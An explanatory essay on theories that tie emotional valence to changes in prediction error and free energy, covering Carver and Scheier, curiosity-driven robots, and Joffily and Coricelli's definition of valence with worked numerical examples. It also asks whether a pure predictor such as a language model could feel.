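# Valence as the dynamics of prediction error, and whether a system that only predicts could feel

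## Prediction error, free energy and valence: what the theories try to connect

Valence is the positive or negative character of a feeling, the quality that separates relief or the taste of cold water on a hot day from nausea or dread. Several theories in psychology, neuroscience and philosophy tie valence to prediction. They hold that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs. Depending on the theory, a feeling is good or bad according to whether prediction errors are shrinking or growing, whether they shrink faster than expected, or how far the brain can rely on its own plans. Whether a system that only predicts, such as a language model learning to guess the next word, could feel depends on which theory one accepts, and often on a premise about action that is easy to miss in the formulas.

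Theories that identify valence with how prediction error changes over time are called error-dynamics accounts. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) lists related earlier theories, including one from 1990 by the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, in which feeling depends on the speed of progress towards a goal. The paper's own proposal does not involve prediction. It equates valence with a change in how strongly a system's variables respond to small changes in one another, which requires no model of the world. The link between valence and prediction is therefore a substantive claim, and current theories compete with it.

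### Valence and felt valence

Pain has two separable parts, one that locates damage in the body and another, its valence, that makes the pain bad. People with pain asymbolia, a rare neurological condition, lack the valence, so they recognise their pain as pain but are indifferent to it.

According to Carruthers (2023) in *On Valence*, valence also gives people and animals a common scale for comparing options when they choose without explicit reasoning. It drives learning, because an outcome that is better than expected raises the value attached to similar outcomes. It also biases perception and attention. None of these functions requires consciousness. People can acquire likes and dislikes from stimuli they never consciously noticed, and valence helps determine which unconscious states receive attention and so become conscious, which it could hardly do if it had to be conscious already.

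Felt valence is valence that someone consciously experiences. A signal could steer choice, learning and attention in the same way without anyone feeling anything. A formula for valence primarily describes such a signal.

Philosophers disagree about what the signal conveys. Carruthers argues that it represents value, roughly "this is good" or "this is bad". Barlassina and Hayward, his main opponents, take it to be a command to have more or less of the experience itself. "Errors are falling" reads more naturally as information than as a command, so a theory built on it needs to explain why that information would motivate anyone.

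The theories explain what would make a conscious state good or bad, but mostly do not say which systems are conscious. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, write that active inference, the framework behind several of these theories, is "not a theory of consciousness per se", although they think that models built with it imply a minimal one. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, use "sentient" for any system that infers the state of the world and acts on it with a purpose, without making any claim about experience.

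### Reaching for a cup

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain works by predicting its sensory input and using the errors to correct itself. The predictions come from a generative model, an internal model of how hidden causes in the world produce the input.

Suppose a woman reaches for a cup on her bedside table in poor light. From memory she expects it 30 centimetres from the edge. Her eyes put it at 36. Prediction error is the observation minus the prediction, which Carl, Mizowaki and colleagues (2025), in *From Representation to Enactment*, write as

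ε = o − g(μ)

where o is the observation, μ is the current belief, and g translates the belief into the input that it implies. Here belief and input are both distances, so g changes nothing and the error is 6 centimetres.

How much the 6-centimetre error counts depends on precision, the inverse of variance, which measures how reliable a prediction or an error is. The error multiplied by its precision, Πε, drives the change in belief. If her eyesight in the dark has a variance of 8 square centimetres, its precision is 1/8 and the weighted error is 0.75. With the lamp on, the variance might drop to 2, and the same 6 centimetres would give a weighted error of 3.

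Her memory also has a precision, and the best estimate is the average of memory and eyesight, each weighted by its precision. If her memory's variance is 4, that estimate is 32 centimetres in the dark and 34 with the lamp on. If the senses get too little weight, beliefs stop responding to evidence, and if they get too much, beliefs follow every random fluctuation. Pezzulo and colleagues note that researchers have used such errors in weighting to explain delusions, depression and psychosis.

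### Free energy

A more general measure of how badly a model is doing is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened: −ln p(o). This is a technical quantity, and nobody need feel surprised. For a model of any size it is usually too hard to compute, because one would have to add up every possible cause of the input. Free energy is a computable stand-in:

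F = −ln p(o) + KL(q(s) ‖ p(s | o))

The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares q(s), the system's current belief about the hidden cause s, with p(s | o), the belief that exact Bayesian reasoning would reach. Because this divergence is never negative, free energy is never less than surprise, and the two are equal when q(s) matches p(s | o).

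The formula looks useless at first, since it contains the very surprise that was too hard to compute. But Whyte and colleagues show how the same quantity rearranges into parts that a system does have to hand:

F = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − E(ln p(o | s))

where E is an average taken under the current belief. The first part, complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from where it stood before the input came. The second, accuracy, measures how well the belief accounts for the input. A belief that chases every flicker gains accuracy and pays for it in complexity.

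If all the distributions are bell curves, free energy reduces to squared errors weighted by precision, plus terms that stay fixed as long as the precisions do. For the cup, with m for the remembered position,

F = ½ Πₒ (o − μ)² + ½ Πₚ (μ − m)² + constant

where Πₒ is the precision of her eyesight and Πₚ that of her memory. In the dark, while she still believes the cup is at 30 centimetres, the two error terms add up to 2.25. When her belief has settled at 32 they add up to 1.5. Free energy has fallen, and Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, defined valence as the speed of such a fall.

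The remaining 1.5 is surprise. Her belief is now the best one available and the divergence is zero, so changing her mind further won't help. To reduce surprise, she has to change what she observes.

### Acting to make a prediction true

Active inference is the theory that organisms reduce prediction error by acting as well as by revising their beliefs. In the formula above, revising a belief shrinks the divergence, while acting replaces the observation with a less surprising one. According to the theory, her brain predicts the sensations of an arm stretching out and fingers closing on a handle, rather than sending a motor command in the usual sense. These predictions are false at first, and reflexes remove the error by moving the arm.

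Reflexes are not enough when there is something to decide. She could grab at once, or switch on the lamp and then reach. Each possible course of action that a system can evaluate and choose is a policy. The observations that a policy would bring do not exist yet, so its score has to be the free energy to expect if one follows it. In a common form, for a single time step, the expected free energy of a policy π is

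G(π) = KL(q(o | π) ‖ p(o | C)) + E(H(p(o | s)))

and lower is better. The first term, risk, is the gap between the outcomes she forecasts under the policy and the outcomes she prefers, which C encodes. The second, ambiguity, is the uncertainty H that would remain about her observations even if she knew the state of the world. Whyte and colleagues illustrate it with exactly this case, turning on a light in a dark room. They also subtract a term for novelty, so that policies which would teach the agent more about how its world works get a better score.

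As an invented example of risk, suppose her preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to ending with the cup in her hand and 0.1 to spilling it. If she grabs in the dark, she forecasts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for these outcomes, and the risk is about 0.31. If she turns on the lamp first, she forecasts 0.9 and 0.1, which matches her preferences, so the risk is zero. In the standard models, a softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities, favours the policy with the lower score. Based on risk alone, she would turn on the lamp first about 58 per cent of the time, and including ambiguity would raise that figure.

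### Preferences written as predictions

In that calculation, 0.9 and 0.6 are both probabilities of the same event, holding the cup. The 0.6 is an ordinary forecast, which she should revise if it keeps failing. The 0.9 is a preference prior, a prediction that works as a goal, so when it conflicts with the facts she acts to make it true instead of giving it up. Similarly, a good forecaster who fell into a cold sea would correctly predict that their body temperature would fall, but their body would go on predicting 37 degrees and shiver to stay close to it.

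Preference priors play the role that rewards play in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its actions. *Active inference* (2019), which compares the two approaches, converts utilities into preferences by setting the prior probability of each outcome to a softmax of its utility. Giving the cup in hand a prior probability of 0.9 and a spill 0.1 therefore amounts to valuing the cup in hand about 2.2 units more than a spill, and only this difference affects the probabilities. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) notes that researchers who put such agents into ordinary reinforcement-learning tasks often just treat the reward signal as the agent's preferred observation.

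Theorists disagree about whether a preference prior is a prediction or a desire under another name. Joffily and Coricelli treat it as a prediction, replacing desired states with expected ones. An agent then has to expect the right things to survive, and a rabbit that expected to visit foxes would soon die. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that it is a desire. They point out that models with explicit policies represent beliefs and preferences separately. An agent can then believe it is in one state while wanting an outcome that has not occurred, and the tension between the two drives its choice.

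In simpler models, the distinction between goals and forecasts is less sharp, because a goal is only a prior with very high precision. Whyte and colleagues describe simulations by Tschantz and others of agents that regulate a bodily variable. When the prior over the set point was too imprecise compared with the signals from the body, the agents stopped correcting the body and changed their beliefs about the set point instead, so the goal became a forecast again. In such models, a prediction is a goal if it resists evidence and the agent has some means of acting on it.

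### Systems that only predict

A pure predictor is a system trained only to predict its inputs, with no policies to choose among. A video model that predicts the next frame is one example. Another is a language model fresh from its main training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) writes the training loss for each token as

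L = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

which is the surprise of the earlier formula. Such a system produces forecasts in abundance. It has no preference prior and no policies, so there is no expected free energy for it to compute. Of the two ways to reduce error it has only one.

Researchers dispute how deep this difference goes. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2025) contrast the passive models of generative AI with those of living organisms, which have to capture and control the sensory consequences of action. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) think the difference is one of degree. A language model's outputs reach users and the web, change the world a little, and can turn up in the training data of its successors. The model lacks, in their view, a fast loop for perceiving the effects of what it has done. Developers also make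 chatbots helpful through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model's outputs influence a reward, so a finished chatbot is no longer a clear case of a pure predictor.

It also matters whether one looks at a model during training or afterwards. During training, a program measures the model's error on each batch of text and adjusts the parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce that error. Kulveit and colleagues liken this process to perception and distinguish it from the trained model it produces.

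A frozen model is a trained model in use whose parameters no longer change. Most AI systems still "remain static after deployment" (*Learning to Discover at Test Time*, 2026). Each token a frozen model reads changes its internal activity, and its later predictions can improve as the context grows. But the software that runs it does not ordinarily compute the loss. And when the model is writing, its next input is its own last output, so there is no outside observation to compare its prediction with.

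Other models keep learning while in use. In *In-Place Test-Time Training*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) let a language model update one matrix in some of its layers as it works, using an objective tailored to next-token prediction. The simplest version of the idea would adjust the weights to reduce the loss after each token of the prompt. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* instead writes the internal state that the next token produces directly into the adjustable weights. A model can therefore learn from what it reads without taking steps to reduce a measured error, and anyone who explains valence by error dynamics would have to decide whether that kind of learning counts.

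*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) counts a system as learning in this way only if information from use persists in it and affects its later predictions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found 87 papers on updating weights during deployment, some of which give the model a periodic "sleep" phase to move recent experience into long-term parameters. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), the model edits its parameters itself. The division between training and use is giving way to a range of timescales, from a single token to a whole training run, and prediction error can fall on one timescale while it rises on another.

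## 1990 to 2010: feeling as the speed of progress, in people and in curious machines

The idea that feeling depends on the speed of progress came before anyone put it in terms of prediction. Carver and Scheier proposed it in 1990 within control theory, the study of systems such as thermostats that use feedback to keep a quantity near a set value. Their theory concerns the gap between where people are and where they want to be, which becomes a prediction error only if one rewrites the goal as a preference prior. At about the same time, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber began rewarding learning programs solely for improving their predictions.

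### Two feedback loops

In Carver and Scheier's theory, a person pursuing a goal runs two feedback loops at once. One, the goal loop, senses the present state, compares it with the goal and produces behaviour that narrows the gap. Goals form a hierarchy. In their example, which Van de Cruys (2017) repeats in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, the hierarchy runs from being a good person down to shovelling snow off the walk.

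The speed loop watches the goal loop at work. It senses how fast the gap is closing and compares this with a reference speed, the pace that the person takes to be adequate. Its output is affect, the psychologists' broad term for good and bad feeling. Progress above the reference speed feels good, progress below it feels bad, and progress exactly at it is neutral. Leaving the scale open, one can write

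affect ∝ speed of progress − reference speed

Suppose two translators are each working on a 300-page novel, and each regards eight pages a day as a decent pace. Anna has 280 pages left and is doing twelve a day, four above her reference pace, so she should feel good. Ben has 15 pages left but is doing only three a day, five below his reference pace, so he should feel bad, even though he will finish in five days and Anna needs more than three weeks. The number of pages left has no direct effect on how either of them feels.

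Carver and Scheier explained this by analogy with motion. The gap is a distance, the speed loop deals with velocity, and a change in velocity, or acceleration, goes with a change in feeling. If Anna slows from twelve pages to nine, she should still feel good, but with a sinking sensation. If Ben speeds up from three to six, his mood should lift even though he is still below par.

The speed of progress drops to zero when people reach a goal, so reaching it should please them less than approaching it. *Control Processes and Affect* (Carver and Scheier, 2012) has an epigraph from a novel whose hero cares for "the going itself, not the arriving". Van de Cruys links this point to an observation by the psychologists Cantor and Kihlstrom that people are often less impressed by an end state the closer they come to it.

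Feeling depends on the reference speed as well as on actual progress. If Anna's publisher brought the deadline forward so that she needed fourteen pages a day, her twelve would start to feel bad, although her progress had not changed. The reference speed also distinguishes this theory from the later definition by Joffily and Coricelli, in which valence is simply the speed at which free energy falls. If Ben's gap were free energy, his three pages a day would count as positive on their definition, because the gap is closing, but as negative for Carver and Scheier. The two theories give opposite signs whenever progress is real but slower than the person's standard.

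The speed loop also corrects deviations in both directions. Someone who feels bad about their progress tries harder, and someone who feels good can ease off and attend to something else, so on this theory people do not try to make as much progress as possible. Carver and Scheier also allowed for things that people want to get away from, for which progress means growing distance.

### Satisfaction and velocity

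Hsee and Abelson (1991) tested a similar idea experimentally in *Velocity Relation*. Earlier research had tied satisfaction to an outcome's position (how good it is) and to its distance from some reference level. Hsee and Abelson added velocity, the speed at which the outcome changes over time.

In one experiment, participants read pairs of imaginary cases, such as changes in class standing or salary, and said which they would find more satisfying. They preferred climbing to a high level over having been there all along, and a fast climb over a slow one. They even preferred a small fast gain to a larger slow one. They would rather have a salary that had always been low than one that had fallen to the same level, and they preferred a slow fall to a fast one.

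This is decent evidence that speed affects how people judge outcomes. It is weaker evidence about feeling, since the participants were comparing descriptions and their own salaries didn't change. It also provides little evidence about prediction. A student who rises through the class exactly as she forecast makes no prediction error, however fast she rises, so the result supports a theory of prediction error only if her ambitions also count as predictions.

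*Velocity Relation* added speed to the older factors, including position, without replacing them. A questionnaire study from the same year, *The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction*, examined when each matters more. Velocity gained weight if the outcome was framed as a change, if it belonged to something people enjoy for its own sake, or if the person controlled it. Carver and Scheier's formula has no term for position, so they would have to explain its influence in some other way, perhaps through the reference speed.

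### Rewarding a machine for learning

Researchers who wanted machines to explore without being given tasks needed a measure of what was worth exploring. *In search of the neural circuits of intrinsic motivation* (2007) reviews the obvious candidates. A machine that seeks the largest prediction errors gets stuck on noise. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) describes a hypothetical robot of this kind that would watch television static for hours. A machine that seeks the smallest errors hardly moves. Psychologists had suggested that people like a moderate amount of novelty, but that description is too vague to program.

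Schmidhuber's answer was to reward improvement. His agents have a predictor, which learns a model of the world, and a separate reinforcement learner, which chooses actions. Whenever the predictor gets better, the reinforcement learner receives a reward. He later put this in terms of compression. A good predictor can store its history of observations in fewer bits, because the length of an event's shortest code is roughly its surprise, measured in bits. The reward is the saving:

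reward = bits needed for the history before learning − bits needed for the same history after learning

If a robot's record of its day takes 1,000 bits to store under its old model and 700 under the new one, the reward is 300. A record of television static takes as many bits after the robot studies it as it did before, so the reward is zero.

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent lives among red and blue boxes. Every red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box holds noise. The agent can learn to open the next red box, though it has never seen what is inside. So it can learn where it is likely to make progress, as well as register progress once it has happened.

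### The algorithm of the curious robot

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, built this kind of curiosity into a physical robot. Their program sorts situations into regions, where a situation is a combination of sensor readings and a possible action. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. At every step the program does the following:

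1. It lists the actions open to the robot, or a random sample if there are infinitely many, and looks up the region that each would fall into.
2. It chooses the action whose region has recently shown the largest fall in error. Some of the time it picks an action at random instead, so that it keeps sampling regions it would otherwise neglect.
3. The region's predictor forecasts the next sensor readings. The robot acts, and the program squares the difference between forecast and result and adds it to the region's list.
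4. The predictor learns from the new example, and the program recalculates the region's learning progress.

Learning progress is

LP = mean error a little earlier − mean error now

with each mean taken over roughly the last 25 errors in the region, and the two means typically 15 errors apart. The averaging keeps a single lucky guess from passing for progress. LP is positive while the predictor is improving and negative while it is getting worse.

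The program cannot measure in advance how much it will learn from an action, so it predicts that a region will yield as much learning as it did last time. The robot acts on this crude forecast of how fast error will fall.

### The leaf in the wind and the white wall

An earlier and simpler version of the idea compared the robot's current error with its error a moment before, regardless of what it had been doing. Van de Cruys quotes an example of the problem from Oudeyer and colleagues. A robot tries to predict how a leaf will move in the wind, which is nearly hopeless, then turns to a white wall and tries to predict whether its colour will change, which is trivial.

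If the robot's error is 9 at the leaf and 1 at the wall, turning from the leaf to the wall would bring a reward of 8, though the robot would have learned nothing. Staying with a toy it was starting to understand might have lowered its error from 5 to 4, for a reward of 1. Oudeyer and Kaplan write in *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity* that a mobile robot following this rule would bump about against the walls, where it cannot predict the bounce, and then stop and look at one.

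The remedy is to compare errors within the same region. If errors at the leaf stay at 9 and errors at the wall stay at 1, progress is zero in both regions, so the machine chooses the toy. Schmidhuber's compression reward avoids the problem differently, by comparing the old and new models on the same history.

A robot almost never meets exactly the same situation twice, so a strict standard of similarity would leave it nothing to compare. *In search of the neural circuits of intrinsic motivation* describes a less obvious problem with very small regions. A fast learner that squashes a plastic toy on the floor would learn to predict the noise within a few tries, stop being rewarded, and never find out what happens when it squashes the toy on the sofa. Oudeyer and colleagues let the program draw the boundaries. It starts with a single region and splits any region that has collected too many examples,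 choosing the cut that makes the outcomes within each half most alike.

Whether error is falling therefore depends on how a system groups its situations. The same series of errors can fall steeply under one grouping and not at all under another, so any theory that identifies valence with the change in error needs a rule for grouping. The right rule for a learning robot is the one that makes it learn, but the right rule for feeling is less clear, because a person who leaves a chaotic party for a quiet street may well feel better without having learned anything.

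### What the robots did

Oudeyer and colleagues first tried the program on a simulated robot with two wheels, a loudspeaker and a toy that responded to sound. The toy moved at random in response to low sounds. It jumped to the robot in response to high sounds, so its distance was easy to predict. It stood still for sounds in the middle range, and the robot could predict the distance only by learning how its wheel speeds affected that distance. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on the high sounds. It moved to the middle range when its errors on the high sounds had levelled off. It largely avoided the low sounds throughout.

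Over 100 repetitions, the curious robot learned the middle range about 2.6 times as fast as a robot acting at random, and slightly more accurately. The random robot was ahead at first because the curious one was still focused on the easy sounds.

The physical robot was an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. It could also turn its head, but it had no information about which action went with which toy. In a typical run it first looked around, then bit and bashed at nothing in particular, and only later aimed at the right toys. To check how often this happened, Oudeyer and colleagues ran 200 simulations with a model fitted to the real robot's data, and the full sequence appeared in 34 per cent of them. In every simulation the robot came to bite the right toy repeatedly, and in 78 per cent it did the same with bashing, although no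 one had programmed either as a goal.

Unlike the people Carver and Scheier describe, these robots have no reference speed. Anna can slow down once she is ahead of hers, but the robot's program always favours the region with the most progress.

### Whether anyone claimed that progress was felt

In all these machines, progress is a number that the program calculates and uses to choose what to do next. None of the robotics papers claims that the machine feels it. *In search of the neural circuits of intrinsic motivation* describes reward in machine learning as "only a numerical quantity" that drives the choice of actions. *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity* comes closest to a claim about emotion. Oudeyer and Kaplan call their mechanism related to emotions because it tags situations as positive or negative, but the tags are real numbers. Schmidhuber uses words like "fun" more freely, but he defines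 fun as the same reward.

Even the definition of curiosity no longer mentions feeling. Psychologists had defined intrinsic motivation as doing something for its inherent satisfaction. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan replace this with a criterion that a robot can meet. Under their definition, an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what they mean.

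The claims about people are bolder. *In search of the neural circuits of intrinsic motivation* proposes that children and adults also act to maximise progress in prediction, and that the background level of dopamine in the brain signals this progress. But the paper also reviews evidence that dopamine has more to do with wanting things than with liking them. After researchers disrupted rats' dopamine systems with injections, the rats stopped searching for sugar water but still drank it when moved close to the bottle. If dopamine does signal progress, it might keep someone going without being what makes the activity pleasant.

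Carver and Scheier said that the output of their loop is felt, but they were writing about people, whose capacity to feel was not in question. The roboticists showed only that a machine can compute a similar quantity and use it, and the use always involved a choice, however slight. *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* includes a robot that only directs its attention to one part of its surroundings. Even there, the measure of interest guides a choice, because the robot could have attended to something else.

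## 2013: valence as the speed at which free energy falls

The curious robots measured their progress in order to choose what to do next, but the definition of valence that Joffily and Coricelli published in 2013 doesn't involve choice. Under this definition, any fall in free energy is good, whatever causes it. Joffily and Coricelli wanted to reconcile the claim that organisms minimise free energy with the older idea that people seek pleasure and avoid pain. If pleasure accompanies falling free energy, a creature that minimises free energy will feel pleasure as it does so.

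### The definition

In symbols,

valence = −F′(t)

where F′(t), the first derivative of free energy, is the speed at which free energy is rising at time t. In a simulation, time moves in steps, and valence is the previous value of free energy minus the present one, so a drop from 5 to 3 gives a valence of +2.

If free energy stays constant, valence is zero whether free energy is high or low, which is hard to reconcile with lasting misery. Joffily and Coricelli defend tying feeling to change by quoting the philosopher Ben-Zeev, who wrote that "loss of misery does not produce a neutral state either, but happiness". They also point to magic tricks and jokes, which give the most pleasure at the moment of understanding, as surprise drops.

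The valence depends on when one takes the two measurements of free energy. For the woman reaching for her cup, free energy was 2.25 when she first saw the cup in the wrong place and 1.5 once her belief had settled. It fell by 0.75, so the valence was positive. But suppose that a moment earlier everything had been exactly where she expected, with free energy at 0 (leaving out the constant). Compared with that moment, free energy rose by 1.5, so the valence is −1.5. The simulation in the 2013 paper makes the second kind of comparison, between free energy after the agent's belief has settled on one outcome and free energy after it has settled on the next.

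In *Free Energy-Based Modeling of Emotional Dynamics in Video Advertisements*, Ushio, Onishi and Yanagisawa (2026) cite the 2013 definition but make the first kind of comparison. Their software lists what appears, such as a logo or a close-up, in each scene of 1,059 food advertisements and fits a model that predicts the sequence. They score a scene's pleasantness by the divergence between the model's belief before the scene and the belief it ought to hold afterwards. This divergence equals the drop in free energy as the belief settles. Because a divergence is never negative, no scene can count as unpleasant on this measure. Ushio and colleagues have not yet compared their scores with viewers' ratings.

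### Mixed feelings

One objection to the definition is that some surprises are pleasant and some fulfilled expectations are unpleasant. Joffily and Coricelli answer that a generative model has several levels. The lowest deals with raw sensory data, and higher levels deal with increasingly abstract causes, up to things like social rank or moral norms. Each level i has its own free energy Fᵢ and therefore its own valence, −Fᵢ′, so the same event can have positive valence at one level and negative valence at another.

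In one of the paper's examples, an old friend who moved to a distant city years ago turns up at the door. The sight violates expectations about where the friend is, so valence is negative at that level, but it also fulfils a more abstract expectation of being close to the people one loves, and there valence is positive. In another example, a pedestrian sees a cyclist riding straight at them. The bicycle moves as physical objects should, which is pleasant in itself, but the sight badly violates the pedestrian's expectation of being safe in the street.

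They treat anxiety in a similar way. When someone with a phobia sees a spider, free energy rises at the level that recognises the animal and at the level concerned with being bitten. In anxiety the surroundings look normal, so the levels that deal with physical things are neutral, while free energy at a more abstract level rises faster and faster. That might explain why anxious people find it hard to name what they are afraid of.

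The examples of the friend and the cyclist both depend on preference priors. After years of living far apart, a good forecaster would have stopped expecting to be near the friend, so the visit is pleasant only if some part of the model still predicts being near the friend despite the evidence. Without preference priors, a surprise could still be welcome for confirming a more abstract forecast, as when an odd clue supports a detective's theory, but not for being something the person wanted.

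The levels also make the theory hard to refute, because with enough of them one can explain any pleasure after the fact as a fulfilled expectation. Joffily and Coricelli reply that researchers should first fix a generative model for the task and then test the definition against it. They do not know which levels matter most for what people feel, but they guess that felt surprise has more to do with the lower levels and felt valence with the higher ones.

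### Hope, fear and relief

Philosophers and psychologists have usually distinguished emotions like hope and happiness by what a person wants and how certain they are. In the paper's example, Lucia is waiting for a train that she wants to be on time. She is happy if she is certain that it is on time and hopeful if she is unsure. Relief and disappointment come when the uncertainty ends.

Joffily and Coricelli put the second derivative of free energy, F″, in place of certainty. If F′ is the velocity of free energy, F″ is its acceleration. The two together give seven emotions:

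| Emotion | F′ | F″ | What free energy is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | negative | negative | falling faster and faster |
| Happiness | negative | positive | falling more and more slowly |
| Fear | positive | positive | rising faster and faster |
| Unhappiness | positive | negative | rising more and more slowly |
| Relief | just below zero | negative | starting to fall after a rise |
| Disappointment | just above zero | positive | starting to rise after a fall |
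| Surprise (neutral) | zero | zero | staying the same |

Suppose a driver enters fog, and her free energy at the level that predicts the road is 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 and then 2 over six steps. With discrete steps, F′ is the change in free energy since the previous step, and F″ is the change in F′.

| Step | F | F′ | F″ | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | |
| 2 | 2 | +1 | | negative, too early to name |
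| 3 | 4 | +2 | +1 | fear |
| 4 | 5 | +1 | −1 | unhappiness |
| 5 | 3 | −2 | −3 | relief, with hope |
| 6 | 2 | −1 | +1 | happiness |

The road is hardest to predict at step 4, but the driver should feel only half as bad then as at step 3, when the fog was thickening fastest. At step 6 she is happy, although she still predicts the road less well than she did before the fog.

On a smooth curve, F′ has to pass through zero to change sign, so every change from a bad feeling to a good one goes through relief, and every change the other way goes through disappointment. When free energy falls at a steady speed, valence is positive, but the scheme has no name for the emotion. Hope ordinarily involves a belief about the future, but here it depends only on the curve up to now. Joffily and Coricelli assume that an agent whose free energy is falling faster and faster hopes for a better state soon.

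Joffily and Coricelli admit that it is unclear what F″ corresponds to in psychology. In *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* (2024), Pattisapu, Verbelen and colleagues object that the scheme conflates valence with arousal, which is how stirred up someone is. They prefer to compute arousal separately, from how uncertain the agent remains after an observation.

### What valence does

In this theory, the function of valence is to signal to an organism when its world may have changed. If its predictions are getting worse, old experience has probably become a poor guide, so the organism should give more weight to what it has just seen. It can keep averaging over the past while its predictions are improving.

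The rule works on the variance of the agent's belief, which measures how unsure the agent is about whatever it is estimating:

ln(new variance) = ln(variance) + λF′ − τ

Here λ, which is never negative, sets how sensitive the agent is to its valence. The other constant, τ, raises or lowers uncertainty regardless of what is happening. Joffily and Coricelli interpret τ as mood, a lasting feeling that is not about anything in particular, and a negative τ as a bad mood. Without the logarithms, the rule multiplies the variance by exp(λF′ − τ).

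With λ = 0.8 and τ = −0.13, values that the paper uses, a rise of 1 in free energy multiplies the variance by about 2.5, and a fall of 1 roughly halves it. If free energy does not change, the bad mood still raises the variance by 14 per cent. Free energy has to fall by more than about 0.16 in a step for the agent to become more certain.

The variance matters because it also sets the speed of learning. Take an agent that is estimating how often a slot machine pays out. It moves its estimate by the variance times the prediction error. If it starts at a 50 per cent chance of a payout with a variance of 1, a single payout takes its estimate to about 60 per cent. If negative valence had first multiplied the variance by 2.5, the same payout would have taken it to 68 per cent, and if positive valence had halved the variance, to 56. (The estimate moves on a logarithmic scale, and each outcome also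 trims the variance, so the steps are not in simple proportion.)

So bad feelings speed learning up and good feelings slow it down. Pattisapu and colleagues summarise the rule the other way round, but the signs in the formula clearly show this direction. Joffily and Coricelli concede that the rule may look "a bit ad hoc", and compare it to established numerical optimisation methods that adjust their step size when an objective does not improve as expected. The comparison is imperfect, because those methods generally respond with smaller steps, while this agent makes bigger changes.

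They also apply the rule to mental illness. They suggest that a lasting bad mood would keep people too unsure of their predictions, which would explain why people with depression react weakly to things they once found pleasant or unpleasant. An extreme good mood would produce the overconfidence of mania. There should be an optimal mood for any given rate of change in the world, so lifting people's mood should help them follow a changing task if they start below that optimum and hinder them if they start above it. The paper includes no experiments on people to test these predictions.

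### The slot machine

Joffily and Coricelli tested the rule on a simulated slot machine that pays either one dollar or nothing. Two agents saw the same 320 outcomes and estimated the chance of a payout as they went along. For the first 100 outcomes, the chance was 50 per cent. For the next 120, it switched between 90 and 10 per cent every 20 outcomes. The last 100 repeated the first 100 in the same order.

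One agent, based on a design by Mathys and colleagues, explicitly estimates volatility, meaning how fast the machine's behaviour is changing. The other wrongly assumes that the chance of a payout never changes, and has only the valence rule to correct for this error.

With λ and τ both at zero, the model can't keep up with changes in the machine's payout rate. Its variance shrinks from 1 to about 0.04 over the first 100 outcomes, after which a single payout shifts its estimate by about half a percentage point. The estimate settles near 50 per cent and stays there while the actual rate swings between 90 and 10 per cent.

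A bad mood alone, with τ = −0.13 and λ still at zero, lets this agent follow the swings about as well as the agent that estimates volatility. The extra 14 per cent of uncertainty after each outcome keeps its variance from shrinking toward zero. In the calm stages the variance levels off at around 0.5, and each outcome then moves the estimate by about six percentage points.

When λ is raised to 0.8, the agent follows the swings faster and more closely. Its uncertainty fluctuates during the volatile stage and then returns to a steady baseline. The agent that estimates volatility also follows the machine, but it is less stable in the last stage than in the first, even though the outcomes in those stages are identical. Its uncertainty rises throughout, and it needs three hidden states and three parameters, compared with two of each for the valence agent.

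The simulation shows that a change in free energy can stand in for an explicit estimate of volatility, but it is weak evidence that the substitute is a good one. Much of the improvement comes from τ, a steady kind of forgetting that does not depend on free energy, so valence itself contributes only the extra speed that comes with λ. Joffily and Coricelli chose the values of τ and λ by hand and compared the agents' curves without giving an overall score. They ran the volatility agent with the parameters that Mathys and colleagues had used, which may partly explain its instability at the end.

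They also checked whether hope and fear, which they define without mentioning uncertainty, still go with it, as the traditional analysis requires. Across 100 new runs with λ = 0.4, the agent's variance after an episode of hope or fear averaged 0.68 in the calm stages and 1.07 in the volatile one, compared with 0.58 and 0.69 after happiness or unhappiness. Uncertainty was therefore higher after hope or fear, as expected, but each figure pools a good feeling with a bad one. The difference could come mainly from fear, because the rule raises uncertainty most when free energy rises fastest.

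### An agent that only watches

The agent in this slot-machine simulation only observes outcomes and updates its estimate. It does not pull the lever, place a bet or decide when to stop, so nothing it believes affects what comes next. The 2013 agents have only a perceptual model, which updates beliefs. Researchers who fit models like the volatility agent to people have to add a response model, which links beliefs to behavior. *Alterations of sensorimotor predictive processes and their electrophysiological signatures in Tourette syndrome* (2025), for example, uses a perceptual model to update beliefs about how reliable a cue is, and a separate response model to turn those beliefs into the speed of a person's reactions.

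The money doesn't affect the agent's valence either, because the agent has no preference prior for winning and its valence depends only on how well it predicts. If the dollars and zeros were swapped, its estimates would be reversed, but its valence would be the same at every step. Once the agent has learned to expect a long run of losses, that run produces the same valence as a long run of wins.

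In this simulation, valence regulates learning in a system with no policies and no goals. The wider theory does include action, and a fall in free energy caused by acting counts as positive valence. But −F′ has the same value however the fall came about, so the definition does not require action.

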